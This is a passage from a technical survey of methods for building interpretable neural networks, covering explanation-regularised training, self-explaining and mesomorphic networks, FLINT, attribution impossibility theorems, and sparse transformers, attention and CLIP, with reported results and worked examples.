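Plumb and colleagues also ran a user study. Participants saw a predicted house price and had to raise it into a target range by changing one feature at a time by a fixed amount. The screen showed how far each change should move the price according to the current explanation, which updated after every change. Each participant worked with two networks side by side, one trained normally and one with ExpO, starting from the same house for both. The researchers randomised which network appeared on which side. They hid the feature names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about houses.

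Sixty people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each completed five rounds. The team dropped six people who had taken an extreme number of steps in some round, probably by clicking at random. The other 54 needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. When asked which network's explanations were more useful, 28 chose the ExpO network's, 11 chose the ordinary network's and 15 had no preference. One participant said the ExpO network "seemed to do what I expected more often". Most of those who preferred the ordinary network liked how quickly they reached the target. Plumb and colleagues think these participants were lucky, because inaccurate explanations can make the price jump into the range by accident.

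This is fairly good evidence that the measure still tracks something useful after a network has trained on it. But the task tested only whether people could steer a prediction, and because the names were hidden, nobody could have noticed an absurd rule, such as the one about asthma and pneumonia. The study also used participants' expectations only for testing, whereas some other penalties build a user's expectations into the loss. Plumb and colleagues warn that local explanations can still be deliberately manipulated and may make people trust a model more than they should.

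### Networks that output their own coefficients

ExpO still relies on a separate program to produce the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make the explanation part of the network. Their self-explaining network computes

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x)

Each hᵢ(x) is either an input feature or a concept the network has learned, such as a diagonal stroke in a digit. Each θᵢ(x) is a coefficient that a neural network computes separately for each input. The explanation is the short list of concepts and their coefficients, and the prediction is the sum of the concepts weighted by those coefficients.

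Writing a network's output as coefficients θ(x) times features h(x) does not by itself make the network interpretable. With one feature and h(x) = x, the network computes f(x) = θ(x)x. A reader will take θ(x) as the amount by which the output rises when x rises by one. By the product rule, the true slope is θ(x) + θ′(x)x, where θ′(x) is the rate at which the coefficient changes. The reader's error is therefore θ′(x)x, which, away from x = 0, is small only if the coefficient changes slowly. For f(x) = x², the coefficient is θ(x) = x, so at x = 1 the coefficient is 1 but the true slope is 2.

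The interpretability term penalises this gap:

Ω(x) = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

The gradient ∇f(x) lists the true slopes, one for each input feature, and J(x) contains the rate at which each concept changes with each feature. When the concepts are the features themselves, Ω measures the distance between the true slopes and the reported coefficients. In the example above, Ω equals 1.

If the network also learns its concepts, another loss term rewards concepts from which a decoder can reconstruct the input. A sparsity penalty limits how many concepts are active at once. Readers learn what a concept stands for by looking at the training examples that activate it most.

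On MNIST, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report an accuracy of 99.11% with λ = 0 and 98.7% with λ = 1, the strongest setting they tried. On COMPAS, a dataset on defendants' risk of reoffending, the network's accuracy was 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. They measured stability by searching for the nearby input that changed the explanation most relative to the change in the concepts, and the self-explaining network was much more stable than LIME and the other methods they tested. They also found that, with the penalty, the network gave consistent explanations for two people in the COMPAS data who differed only in recorded race.

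The design faces two objections. First, Plumb and colleagues found that ExpO could train a significantly more accurate but slightly less interpretable network, and that with a larger λ it gave much better explanations at equal accuracy. They were comparing their own method with a rival's, so the result needs independent confirmation. Second, *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) describes altered inputs that leave the network's output unchanged but greatly change its explanation. The coefficients were stable, but the part of the network that turns the input into concepts was not. Penalizing the coefficients does not correct this, since an explanation consists of both coefficients and concepts.

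### Right predictions from wrong coefficients

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens without such a penalty. A mesomorphic network is designed for tabular data and works much like a self-explaining network with the raw features as its concepts. For each input, a neural network produces an intercept w₀ and a coefficient for each feature, and the prediction is w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on. The original version had no loss term that tied the coefficients to the network's behaviour.

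Suppose the true function is y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 3. At the point (2, 4), the correct output is 1 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 14. The network can produce 14 with the true coefficients, but also with coefficients of 7 and 0, because 7 × 2 + 0 × 4 = 14. The task loss is the same in both cases. A network could make a similar substitution at every input and predict perfectly while its coefficients show x₂ as having no effect.

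The original design penalised the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients (L1) to keep explanations short. Hammer and colleagues argue that this makes matters worse. For inputs of 2 and 4 and a prediction of 14, the penalty would favour coefficients of 0 and 3.5, which sum to 3.5, over the true coefficients, which sum to 4. It would not favour 7 and 0, which also give 14 but sum to 7. In general, the penalty for a given prediction is smallest when all the weight is on the largest input, counting the intercept as an input of 1. When all the features are close to zero, the weight therefore goes to the intercept, and the explanation shows no feature having any effect.

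This happened in a test where the true function was 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise. The table gives the coefficients at one test point, where both features were small.

| | Truth | Original network | With the new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Mean squared error on all test data | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

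The two networks predict about equally well, but only one has usable coefficients.

Hammer and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of penalising the squared distance between the coefficients and the true slopes, which is similar to the penalty in self-explaining networks. They argue that the slope at a single point can reflect small, noisy fluctuations in the network instead of the broader trend. The penalty also contains a derivative, so gradient descent has to differentiate it again, which uses much more memory and time when there are many features.

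Their alternative, local fidelity regularisation, checks whether the coefficients from one input predict the network's output at nearby points. For each training input x, they choose a neighbour x′ with the same class or a similar target value, and create a new point x̃ at a random position on the line between them. The penalty over K such points is

Ω(x) = (1/K) × Σ (f(x̃ₖ) − w₀(x) − w(x)·x̃ₖ)²

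In the example, the point (2, 5) lies halfway between (2, 4) and a neighbour at (2, 6), and the network predicts 17 there. The coefficients 7 and 0 from the original point still give 14, so the gap is 3, which adds 9 to the sum. The true coefficients give 17 and add nothing. ExpO tests whether any linear formula fits nearby, whereas this term tests the formula that the network outputs.

On synthetic data with known answers, the penalty greatly reduced the error in the size of the reported effects. For a function with sudden steps, the error fell from 3.95 to 0.13, compared with 3.20 for LIME. A large improvement is expected here because this error measure closely resembles the penalty itself. On the other measures, which check whether an explanation ranks the features correctly, the penalty had no consistent advantage over LIME or SHAP, another popular explanation method.

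Average AUC on seven real datasets rose slightly, from 0.808 to 0.818. It fell on two of them, most clearly on one with 1,636 features, where it went from 0.787 to 0.752. Hammer and colleagues attribute that drop to an unreliable choice of λ on the validation data. Plain logistic regression averaged 0.820, and its coefficients are the same for every input, so on these datasets a user who wanted readable coefficients could have had them without a neural network.

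### A predictor and an interpreter trained together

Self-explaining and mesomorphic networks both restrict the form of the predictor. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) introduces FLINT, a method that leaves the predictor unrestricted and trains a second network, the interpreter, alongside it. The interpreter converts the outputs of some of the predictor's hidden layers into a few dozen attributes, which are meant to correspond to visual patterns such as long sleeves or wheels. A linear classifier then predicts the class from the attributes, and the explanation lists the attributes that contributed most.

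The loss adds several terms to the predictor's task loss. Output fidelity penalises disagreement between the interpreter and the predictor. Input fidelity penalises a decoder's error in reconstructing the image from the attributes. Conciseness favours few active attributes for each image, and diversity favours using different attributes across images.

Parekh and colleagues measure conciseness and diversity with entropy, which is low when one attribute dominates and high when activity is spread evenly. They convert the activations v into shares pᵢ = exp(vᵢ)/Σ exp(vⱼ), and the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. With three attributes, activations of (5, 0, 0) have an entropy of about 0.08, while (1, 1, 1) has 1.10. Training lowers the entropy for each image to make explanations concise, and raises the entropy of the average activations over a batch to make them diverse. If one image activates (5, 0, 0)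 and another (0, 5, 0), each is concise and their average, (2.5, 2.5, 0), has an entropy of 0.83. If both images activate (5, 0, 0), the average has an entropy of only 0.08, so the diversity term discourages the network from relying on the same attribute for every image.

Introducing every loss term at once often led to poor results, so the team adds them over several epochs, or passes through the training data. The first two epochs use the task loss and input fidelity. The third adds output fidelity, and the fourth adds conciseness and diversity.

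| Images | Accuracy of ordinary network | Accuracy of FLINT predictor | Accuracy of FLINT interpreter | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 90.4% | 90.5% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 84.7% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 93.2% |
| QuickDraw sketches | 85.3% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 90.8% |

The predictor loses almost no accuracy. The researchers asked 20 people whether written descriptions of the attributes matched pictures of what activated those attributes. Respondents agreed with 77.5% of the correct descriptions and rejected 83.7% of the deliberately wrong ones. People can evidently recognise the patterns, but the survey did not test whether the predictor relies on them.

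Parekh and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee the interpreter's faithfulness, because it shares early layers with the classifier but reaches its decisions separately. They suggest using the interpreter as the final classifier where faithfulness matters most. This would lower accuracy by half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by nearly four points on FashionMNIST. They also fitted interpreters to ordinary networks that had already been trained, and report that the explanations were still meaningful and of high fidelity, which weakens the case for training the interpreter and classifier together.

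### What attributions cannot show

Many explanations are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves results that undermine the use of attributions in the loss for two of the most common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A hospital might use such a loss to penalise any attribution to a watermark on its X-rays, for instance, because it wants the network to ignore the watermark.

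Both methods compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image or the average of the training data. People often cite two properties in their favour. The methods are complete, meaning the attributions add up to the difference between the network's output at the input and its average output on the baseline. They are also linear, meaning that when features do not interact, each feature's attribution depends only on its own part of the function.

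An example with one feature shows the problem. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the input x = 1, so completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0). Suppose network A's output falls from 0 at the baseline to −1 at x = 0.5, then climbs back to 0 at x = 1, where it is still rising. Network B's output rises from 0 to 1, then drops back to 0 at x = 1, where it is still falling. Both attributions are zero, even though both outputs depend on the feature and a small increase in x above 1 would raise A's output and lower B's.

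Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, there is a network that has both. The proof requires two mild conditions: the type of network must be flexible enough to represent simple piecewise linear functions, and the baseline must include points away from the input. No rule based on such attributions can therefore reliably tell two behaviours apart. A rule's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a behaviour that is present, and its specificity is the probability that it reports nothing when the behaviour is absent. In the worst case over all the networks, the two add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

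A worst case might be rare in practice, so the team also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well each method could be used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simple slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

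A low penalty on SHAP values during training therefore does not show that the network ignores the watermark. Penalties that make attributions follow an expert's ordering of the features have the same weakness if they use a complete and linear attribution method. ExpO does not fix this problem with SHAP. Networks A and B are both exactly linear near x = 1, so their local explanations are exact, but SHAP still gives zero because it depends on the network's behavior far from that point. A network trained for good local explanations therefore needs to be explained with a local method.

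The theorems do not cover ExpO, self-explaining networks or local fidelity regularisation, whose loss terms compare the explanation with the network's behaviour close to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that using the plain slope always gives the correct answer to the sensitivity question for small enough changes. For larger changes, they offer no efficient method with a guarantee.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that linear attributions to single features can fail even on very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, but attributions to whole groups of features can succeed. A loss term based on groups might therefore avoid some of these failures, although a person or another part of the network would have to choose the groups.

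Bilodeau and colleagues give a guarantee for a method that states the question precisely and then runs the network many times near the input. One such question is whether a 5% change in any of ten watermark pixels can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect this effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A hospital could do that many runs on a finished network, but not for every image at every training step. ExpO does a similar check by sampling around each training input, which takes less computation but lacks the guarantee.

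## Sparse weights and small circuits

A local explanation shows how a network's output changes near one input, but not how the network computes that output. On another view, people understand a behaviour when they can trace it by hand from the input, through every unit involved, to the output. Nobody can do this in an ordinary network, because each unit connects to thousands of others. If each unit read from only a few units and wrote to only a few, the circuit for one behaviour might be small enough to draw. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have tested this idea most fully, and they report circuits that often fit on a whiteboard.

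### Superposition

Units in ordinary language models often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that combines several units. For example, two units can represent three features using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the units hold (1, 0). Taking the dot product with each direction gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network can discard the negative ones. When the first two features occur together, the units hold (0.5, 0.87), and both features have a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well as long as features rarely coincide. But the first unit is used for all three features, so a reader can learn little from its value alone.

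Researchers usually deal with superposition after training by fitting a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a much longer list of values, nearly all of them zero. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* that this does not show whether the model itself uses the features the autoencoder finds.

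A tight limit on the number of weights in a network favours networks that keep concepts apart. If a concept is spread over ten units, every neuron that uses it needs ten weights to read it, but only one if the concept has its own unit. The limit probably has to cover the whole network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that made the neurons in a layer compete, so that a few dominated and the rest became only weakly active. The weakly active neurons still carried mixtures of features, and a later rescaling step could amplify them again.

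### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues train transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on Python code. For each token, or piece of text, a transformer keeps a list of values called the residual stream. Each position in the list is a channel. Neurons and attention heads read from channels and write their results back. Neurons work on one token at a time, and attention heads carry information between tokens. Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 channels.

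After each gradient step, the training program keeps only the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix contains 0.80, 0.05, −0.30 and 0.02 and the limit is two, it becomes 0.80, 0, −0.30 and 0. A zeroed weight can return only if a single step makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight kept. The limit therefore starts by allowing every weight to be nonzero and tightens steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, it ends at about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. A milder limit on activations allows one in four values to be nonzero wherever units read or write.

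The loss contains only cross-entropy. Sparsity is a constraint, and nothing in training measures circuit size or rewards small circuits. The team also tried the random gates of Louizos and colleagues, which penalize the number of nonzero weights. On a toy language task, the gates gave a slightly higher loss than the constraint at every level of sparsity. With a strong penalty, training often switched off all the weights and the network stopped learning, so the team had to set a minimum value for the penalty.

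### Finding and scoring the smallest circuit

Gao and colleagues score a trained model using 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions. In one, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable is a set or a string.

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest circuit through a neuron reads one channel and writes to one, so it has three nodes and two edges.

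For each task, a pruning program looks for the smallest set of nodes that achieves a cross-entropy of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct completion. It removes a node by fixing its value at the average over the training data. Trying every subset is impossible, so the program learns a number τ for each node and keeps the node if τ is above zero. It adjusts these numbers to reduce

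task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

while the network's own weights stay fixed. This has the form of the combined objective, but it trains the choice of nodes and leaves the network as it was. The search starts from λ = 0.0001, so removing 100 nodes is worth an increase of 0.01 in task loss.

Like the weight count, the keep-or-remove rule has no useful gradient. The program applies the true rule when it runs the network, but calculates the gradient as if the rule were the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(−τ)). It holds τ between −1 and 1, where the slope of this curve stays between about 0.20 and 0.25, so every node receives a usable gradient, including nodes that are currently out of the circuit. Using this surrogate gradient produces far smaller circuits than ranking the nodes by their estimated effect on the task loss.

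The model's score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the 20 tasks. Two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100, compared with an ordinary average of 505, so one large circuit does not dominate the score. The team tunes the pruning settings separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time, so scoring one model takes 5,120 runs. That is too much computation to repeat at every training step, which is a practical reason to constrain the weights and measure the circuits afterwards.

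Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar prediction error on the training data. The ratio was similar at stricter and looser target losses. Part of the reduction follows from the sparsity constraint, because the program prunes nodes but the score is the number of edges. If 20 nodes feed 20 others, a dense network can have 400 edges between them, while a sparse one may have only 20. A smaller score therefore does not by itself show that the circuit has fewer nodes or that a person can say what each one does.

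### How the model closes a string

Gao and colleagues analyzed three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

In the first layer, one neuron acts as a quote detector, becoming active on any opening quotation mark, single or double. A second neuron acts as a classifier, with a positive value on a double mark and a negative value on a single one. For example, the detector and classifier might have values of 1 and +1 on a double mark, 1 and −1 on a single mark, and 0 and 0 on every other token.

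An attention head in layer 10 then moves this information to the final token of the string. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then copies a value from the tokens that match best. Here the key comes from the quote detector, so the query matches the opening mark. The value comes from the classifier, so the head copies +1 or −1 to the final token. A positive value makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

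The four components in this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The team is therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit by following connections, without any examples of the task. The other two circuits are more entangled. One of them decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its main components have 283 connections, and supporting components that the team left out of its description have another 1,217.

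The bracket circuit provides better evidence of understanding, because it allowed the team to predict two kinds of mistake, which a wrong account of the mechanism would be unlikely to do. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If two opening brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.05 over forty. The model should therefore mistake a long enough nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. As the team also predicted, an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list made the model close two brackets.

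### Whether the circuit is the real mechanism

Fixing every node outside a circuit at its average left the task loss at the target, so the circuit is sufficient for the task. It is also necessary, because fixing only the few nodes inside it badly damaged performance.

These checks can miss nodes that matter, because a node that is harmless when fixed at its average might still affect the task at the values it normally takes. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node with any value that occurs in training. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass in early experiments, and they acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet it. Jacob Drori's forum post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) replicates their main results and presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not match the computation in the full model, in which case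 a reader could understand a circuit completely and still be wrong about the model.

A circuit also covers only one task, and its units may do something else on other inputs. Some nodes in the string circuit kept the same meaning across all the training data, but others did not. A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, therefore examines individual weights across the full training data, using a language model to automate the work.

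Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They also tested whether the strength of a node's activity mattered by replacing the nodes in each circuit with on-off switches. A node that works as a switch is easier to explain, because the reader needs to know only when it is on. Allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but generally made them work less well with switches, so the best level of sparsity would depend on which measure was used.

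### The cost of weight sparsity

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is mainly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip built for sparse networks could not close the gap, because it would need extra space for wiring to route each weight separately.

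Sparsity also reduces capability. When the total number of weights, including zeros, is fixed, reducing the share that are nonzero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. The later conference version by Gao and colleagues repeats this finding. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes circuits smaller and predictions better. But the team has not been able to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and considers it unlikely that the method will ever produce a frontier model. Longer training lowered prediction error but generally enlarged the circuits.

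A small sparse model can be used to study an existing dense one, which avoids training a large sparse model. The team trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with bridges that translate between their activity at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single mark instead of a double one. A second test, on predicting a colon or a new line, had a weaker effect, and the team describes these results as preliminary.

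Training with sparse weights is also harder to justify if ordinary networks are easier to interpret than people assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and they use those neurons to trace circuits directly.

### Removing attention links from a trained model

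Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, leave the weights dense and reduce the links between tokens. In an ordinary attention head, every token takes at least a little information from every earlier token. The team starts from a finished language model and puts a random gate on each link, much as Louizos and colleagues do for weights. The gate between tokens i and j is open with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where qᵢ is the query from one token, kⱼ is the key from the other, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that the pruning program uses. The interpretability term is the expected number of open gates:

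Ω = Σ σ(qᵢ·kⱼ)

The sum covers every pair of tokens in every head. A closed gate blocks its link completely, so the network cannot lower Ω while passing the same information through many weak links.

Training minimises Ω subject to the task loss staying at or below a target. A multiplier on the task loss rises when the loss is above the target and falls when it is below, so nobody has to choose λ in advance. The target was 3.50 for GPT-2, a small language model whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo, whose original loss was 2.25. Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. At the targets, the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo, so the paper's claim to keep performance intact is not quite right.

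GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo kept 0.44%. The team trained GPT-2 on 64-token passages, so its average head kept far fewer than one link per token. A rule that kept the strongest link for each token, similar to the one Gao and colleagues apply to weights, could not make GPT-2 this sparse because every token would keep at least one link.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of attention components that accounts for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original 61. In four other comparisons, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The reduction in heads is the stronger evidence, because training directly penalised links but not the number of heads.

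The method works on much larger models than weight sparsity does and takes far less compute. It also simplifies the model less, because it leaves the neurons unchanged. A reader can see which tokens supplied information to an answer but not necessarily how the neurons processed it. Draye and colleagues warn against treating the sparse circuits as complete explanations.

### Sparse descriptions of images and captions

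CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and captions into lists of values, trained so that an image and its own caption get similar lists. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) makes only two changes. It sets any negative value in the final list to zero, and it makes the list 72 times longer, with 55,296 positions. Neither change limits the networks' weights or links.

Nearly all positions end up at zero, even though the loss doesn't penalize active ones. CLIP measures the similarity of two lists by scaling them to the same magnitude, multiplying them position by position, and adding the results. The lists (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of zero even though both positions are active in each, because the products cancel. Without negative values, products can't cancel, so two lists have a similarity of zero only if no position is active in both. Training lowers the similarity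 between the lists of unrelated images and captions, which drives positions to zero.

In small-scale tests, two explicit limits, an L1 penalty and a rule that kept the 512 largest values, gave lower accuracy than setting negative values to zero. Both limits cut the number of active positions from the start of training. Setting negative values to zero let the sparsity develop gradually, which Qin and colleagues think gave the networks more room to learn.

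They trained two full-size versions on 2.2 billion image-caption pairs. A cap on how sharply the loss separates matching from non-matching pairs controls how many positions stay active.

| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active positions | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Classifying images, average of six tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Fine-grained classification, average of six tests | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
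| Classifying marked objects | 53.3% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |
| Clarity | not reported | 0.549 | 0.559 |

Clarity is the average similarity between images that activate the same position, as measured by a separate, ordinary CLIP network. A position that responds only to dogs scores higher than one that responds to dogs and invoices. The best sparse autoencoder in the comparison scored 0.521, and the average for the image collection was 0.485. Sparse CLIP ranked higher, but the differences are small. The comparison had no human participants, and in other vision models sparse activity has not predicted how well people can interpret a unit.

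Most positions respond to both images and words, so a reader can name a position by finding the words that activate it most. The researchers found positions for dogs, British symbols and the footballer David Beckham. They also connected the network to a language model that describes images. When they switched off the positions for a dog and switched on those for a cat, the description changed to match.

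### A sparse bottleneck in every layer

Mack and colleagues' ParityTransformer is a language model with a sparse step before the neurons in every layer. This step rewrites the residual stream as a long list of features, keeps only those that match it most strongly, and rebuilds the neurons' input from those alone. The neurons cannot use information missing from the sparse list, so this step guarantees that the model computes with those features.

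Learning a direction for every feature would require a large table in each layer. In one comparison, these tables would have increased a model from 1.3 billion parameters to 4.5 billion. The ParityTransformer instead calculates each direction from the feature's number, written in binary. For each value in the direction, a fixed rule selects some of the binary digits. The value is positive if the selected digits contain an even number of ones and negative otherwise. For example, feature 5 is 101 in binary, so a rule that selects the first two digits, 1 and 0, gives a negative value. The team chose the rules so that any two directions are nearly at right angles, which keeps the features from interfering with one another. The team also arranged the features in a hierarchy so that the model checks only those related to features already active.

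The smaller model needed 20 billion tokens of training text to match a dense model trained on 2.13 billion, or 9.4 times as many. The larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, needed 6.7 times as many. Each token also takes longer to process, and the team estimates that training the larger model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model. This is far below the 100 to 1,000 times for weight sparsity, but the ParityTransformer leaves its weights dense and its attention heads unrestricted. When the team put the sparse step before attention as well, they found the result less interpretable.

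The interpretability results are mixed. On three well-studied tasks, changing the model's answer required editing fewer features than with sparse autoencoders. The ParityTransformer also did better at steering, in which researchers strengthen a feature to bring a concept into the text. Its best score was 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the dense model, and its text stayed more fluent. It showed almost no feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead.

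But it did worse than sparse autoencoders on automated interpretability, where a language model describes each feature and then tries to recognise new examples of it. Mack and colleagues cite findings that sparse autoencoders fitted to untrained, random networks score nearly as well on such tests, so the lower score may be only weak evidence that its features are less interpretable. Still, the ranking of the two methods depends on the measure.

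### Whether sparsity has to cost performance

Qin and colleagues conclude that a network can gain interpretability without losing performance, whereas Gao and colleagues find a clear trade-off between the two. The table lists what each of the four methods restricts and what its drawbacks are.

| Method | What it restricts | Reported cost | Main evidence of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Nonzero weights throughout the network | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Circuits about 16 times smaller |
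| Sparse attention | Links between tokens | Task loss higher by 0.02 to 0.04 | 5.4 to 97 times fewer links in circuits |
| Sparse CLIP | Active positions in the final output | Retrieval lower by about 2 to 6 points; 14% more parameters in the image network | Higher Clarity than sparse autoencoders |
| ParityTransformer | Active features before the neurons in each layer | 8 to 14 times the training cost | Better editing and steering, worse automated descriptions |

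Sparse CLIP simplifies only the final description of an image, and the network that produces it is as dense as before. A reader can see that the "dog" position is active, but tracing how the network recognised the dog is no easier. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have to do all their computation with few connections, which is a much stronger constraint. In a forum post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes sparse weights as a very straightforward way to make interactions between features sparse, but at a "terrible cost" in training. Clarity does not measure interactions between features.

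The performance tests also differ. Gao and colleagues measure the loss on every token, which rises with even a slight fall in the probability of the right answer. Classification accuracy falls only when another label becomes more probable than the right one. It also usually depends on one main subject per image, and Qin and colleagues suspect that their networks capture that subject at the expense of the rest. On the retrieval test, where captions often mention several things, the sparse versions scored 1.8 to 5.7 percentage points lower. The claim that sparsity doesn't reduce performance therefore holds for average classification accuracy but not for every use of CLIP.

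Sparse CLIP also shows a trade-off. Reducing active positions from 0.66% to 0.47% raised Clarity but lowered both classification averages and both retrieval scores. In small-scale tests, further restrictions on activity substantially reduced accuracy. Both teams therefore found that increasing sparsity eventually reduces performance, and they disagree mainly about whether the initial increases do too.

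The extra parameters in Sparse CLIP might explain that first part, though Qin and colleagues leave the question open. Their small-scale tests suggest that the extra parameters are not the whole explanation, because lengthening the list improved accuracy only when they also set negative values to zero. Setting negative values to zero without lengthening the list reduced accuracy. Gao and colleagues similarly found that a wider network could offset some of the harm from sparse weights, so a comparison that holds network size fixed tends to make sparsity look more harmful than one that lets the network grow.

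## Scores taken from people or trained to imitate them

If interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model, it depends partly on the people. A decision tree with ten questions might be easy for the engineer who built it but slow for a nurse on a night shift. On this view, the interpretability term should be based on how well people perform with the model. Properties that a researcher can compute without consulting anyone, such as tree depth, the fit of a local formula or the size of a circuit, matter only if they predict that performance.

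Barez and colleagues give formulas for several measures of this kind. The explanation utility is

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

where a person tries to predict the model's output on new inputs. If people predict 80% of outputs correctly with the explanation and 60% without it, the utility is 0.2. The subtraction matters because people can often guess an output without any help. Debugging utility is the same difference for the probability that a person fixes one of the model's errors. A further measure checks whether people read an explanation in the same way, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. Two readers who agree on 80% of labels, when chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.6.

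Training can't stop at every gradient step for an experiment with people, so researchers either ask people about a small number of finished models or build a computable substitute for their answers.

### Choosing the model that people follow fastest

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, include people directly in the search for a model. They look for the model M with the highest value of

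p(X|M) × p(M)

The likelihood p(X|M) is high when a model M accounts well for the data X. The prior p(M) is the weight a model has before anyone looks at the data, and here it is higher for models that people find easier to use. Maximising the product p(X|M)p(M) is the same as minimising −ln p(X|M) − ln p(M), so the first term corresponds to the task loss and the second to Ω.

Lage and colleagues estimate a prior over models from people's response times, whereas most priors are formulas, such as the prior favouring small weights that corresponds to the L1 penalty. Participants receive a model and an input and work out what the model predicts, which tests simulatability. The model's score on that input is a maximum time minus the average time people took, or zero if the average exceeds the maximum. With a maximum of 60 seconds, a tree that takes people 20 seconds on average scores 40. The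 prior is proportional to the model's average score over a sample of inputs.

Every estimate of the prior needs a user study, so the method does as much as it can by computer first:

1. Train several hundred varied models and discard any whose accuracy is below a threshold.
2. Run a user study on one of the remaining models.
3. Predict the response time for every untested model, with an uncertainty for each prediction.
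4. Run the next study on the model with the lowest value of predicted time minus uncertainty, then return to step 3.

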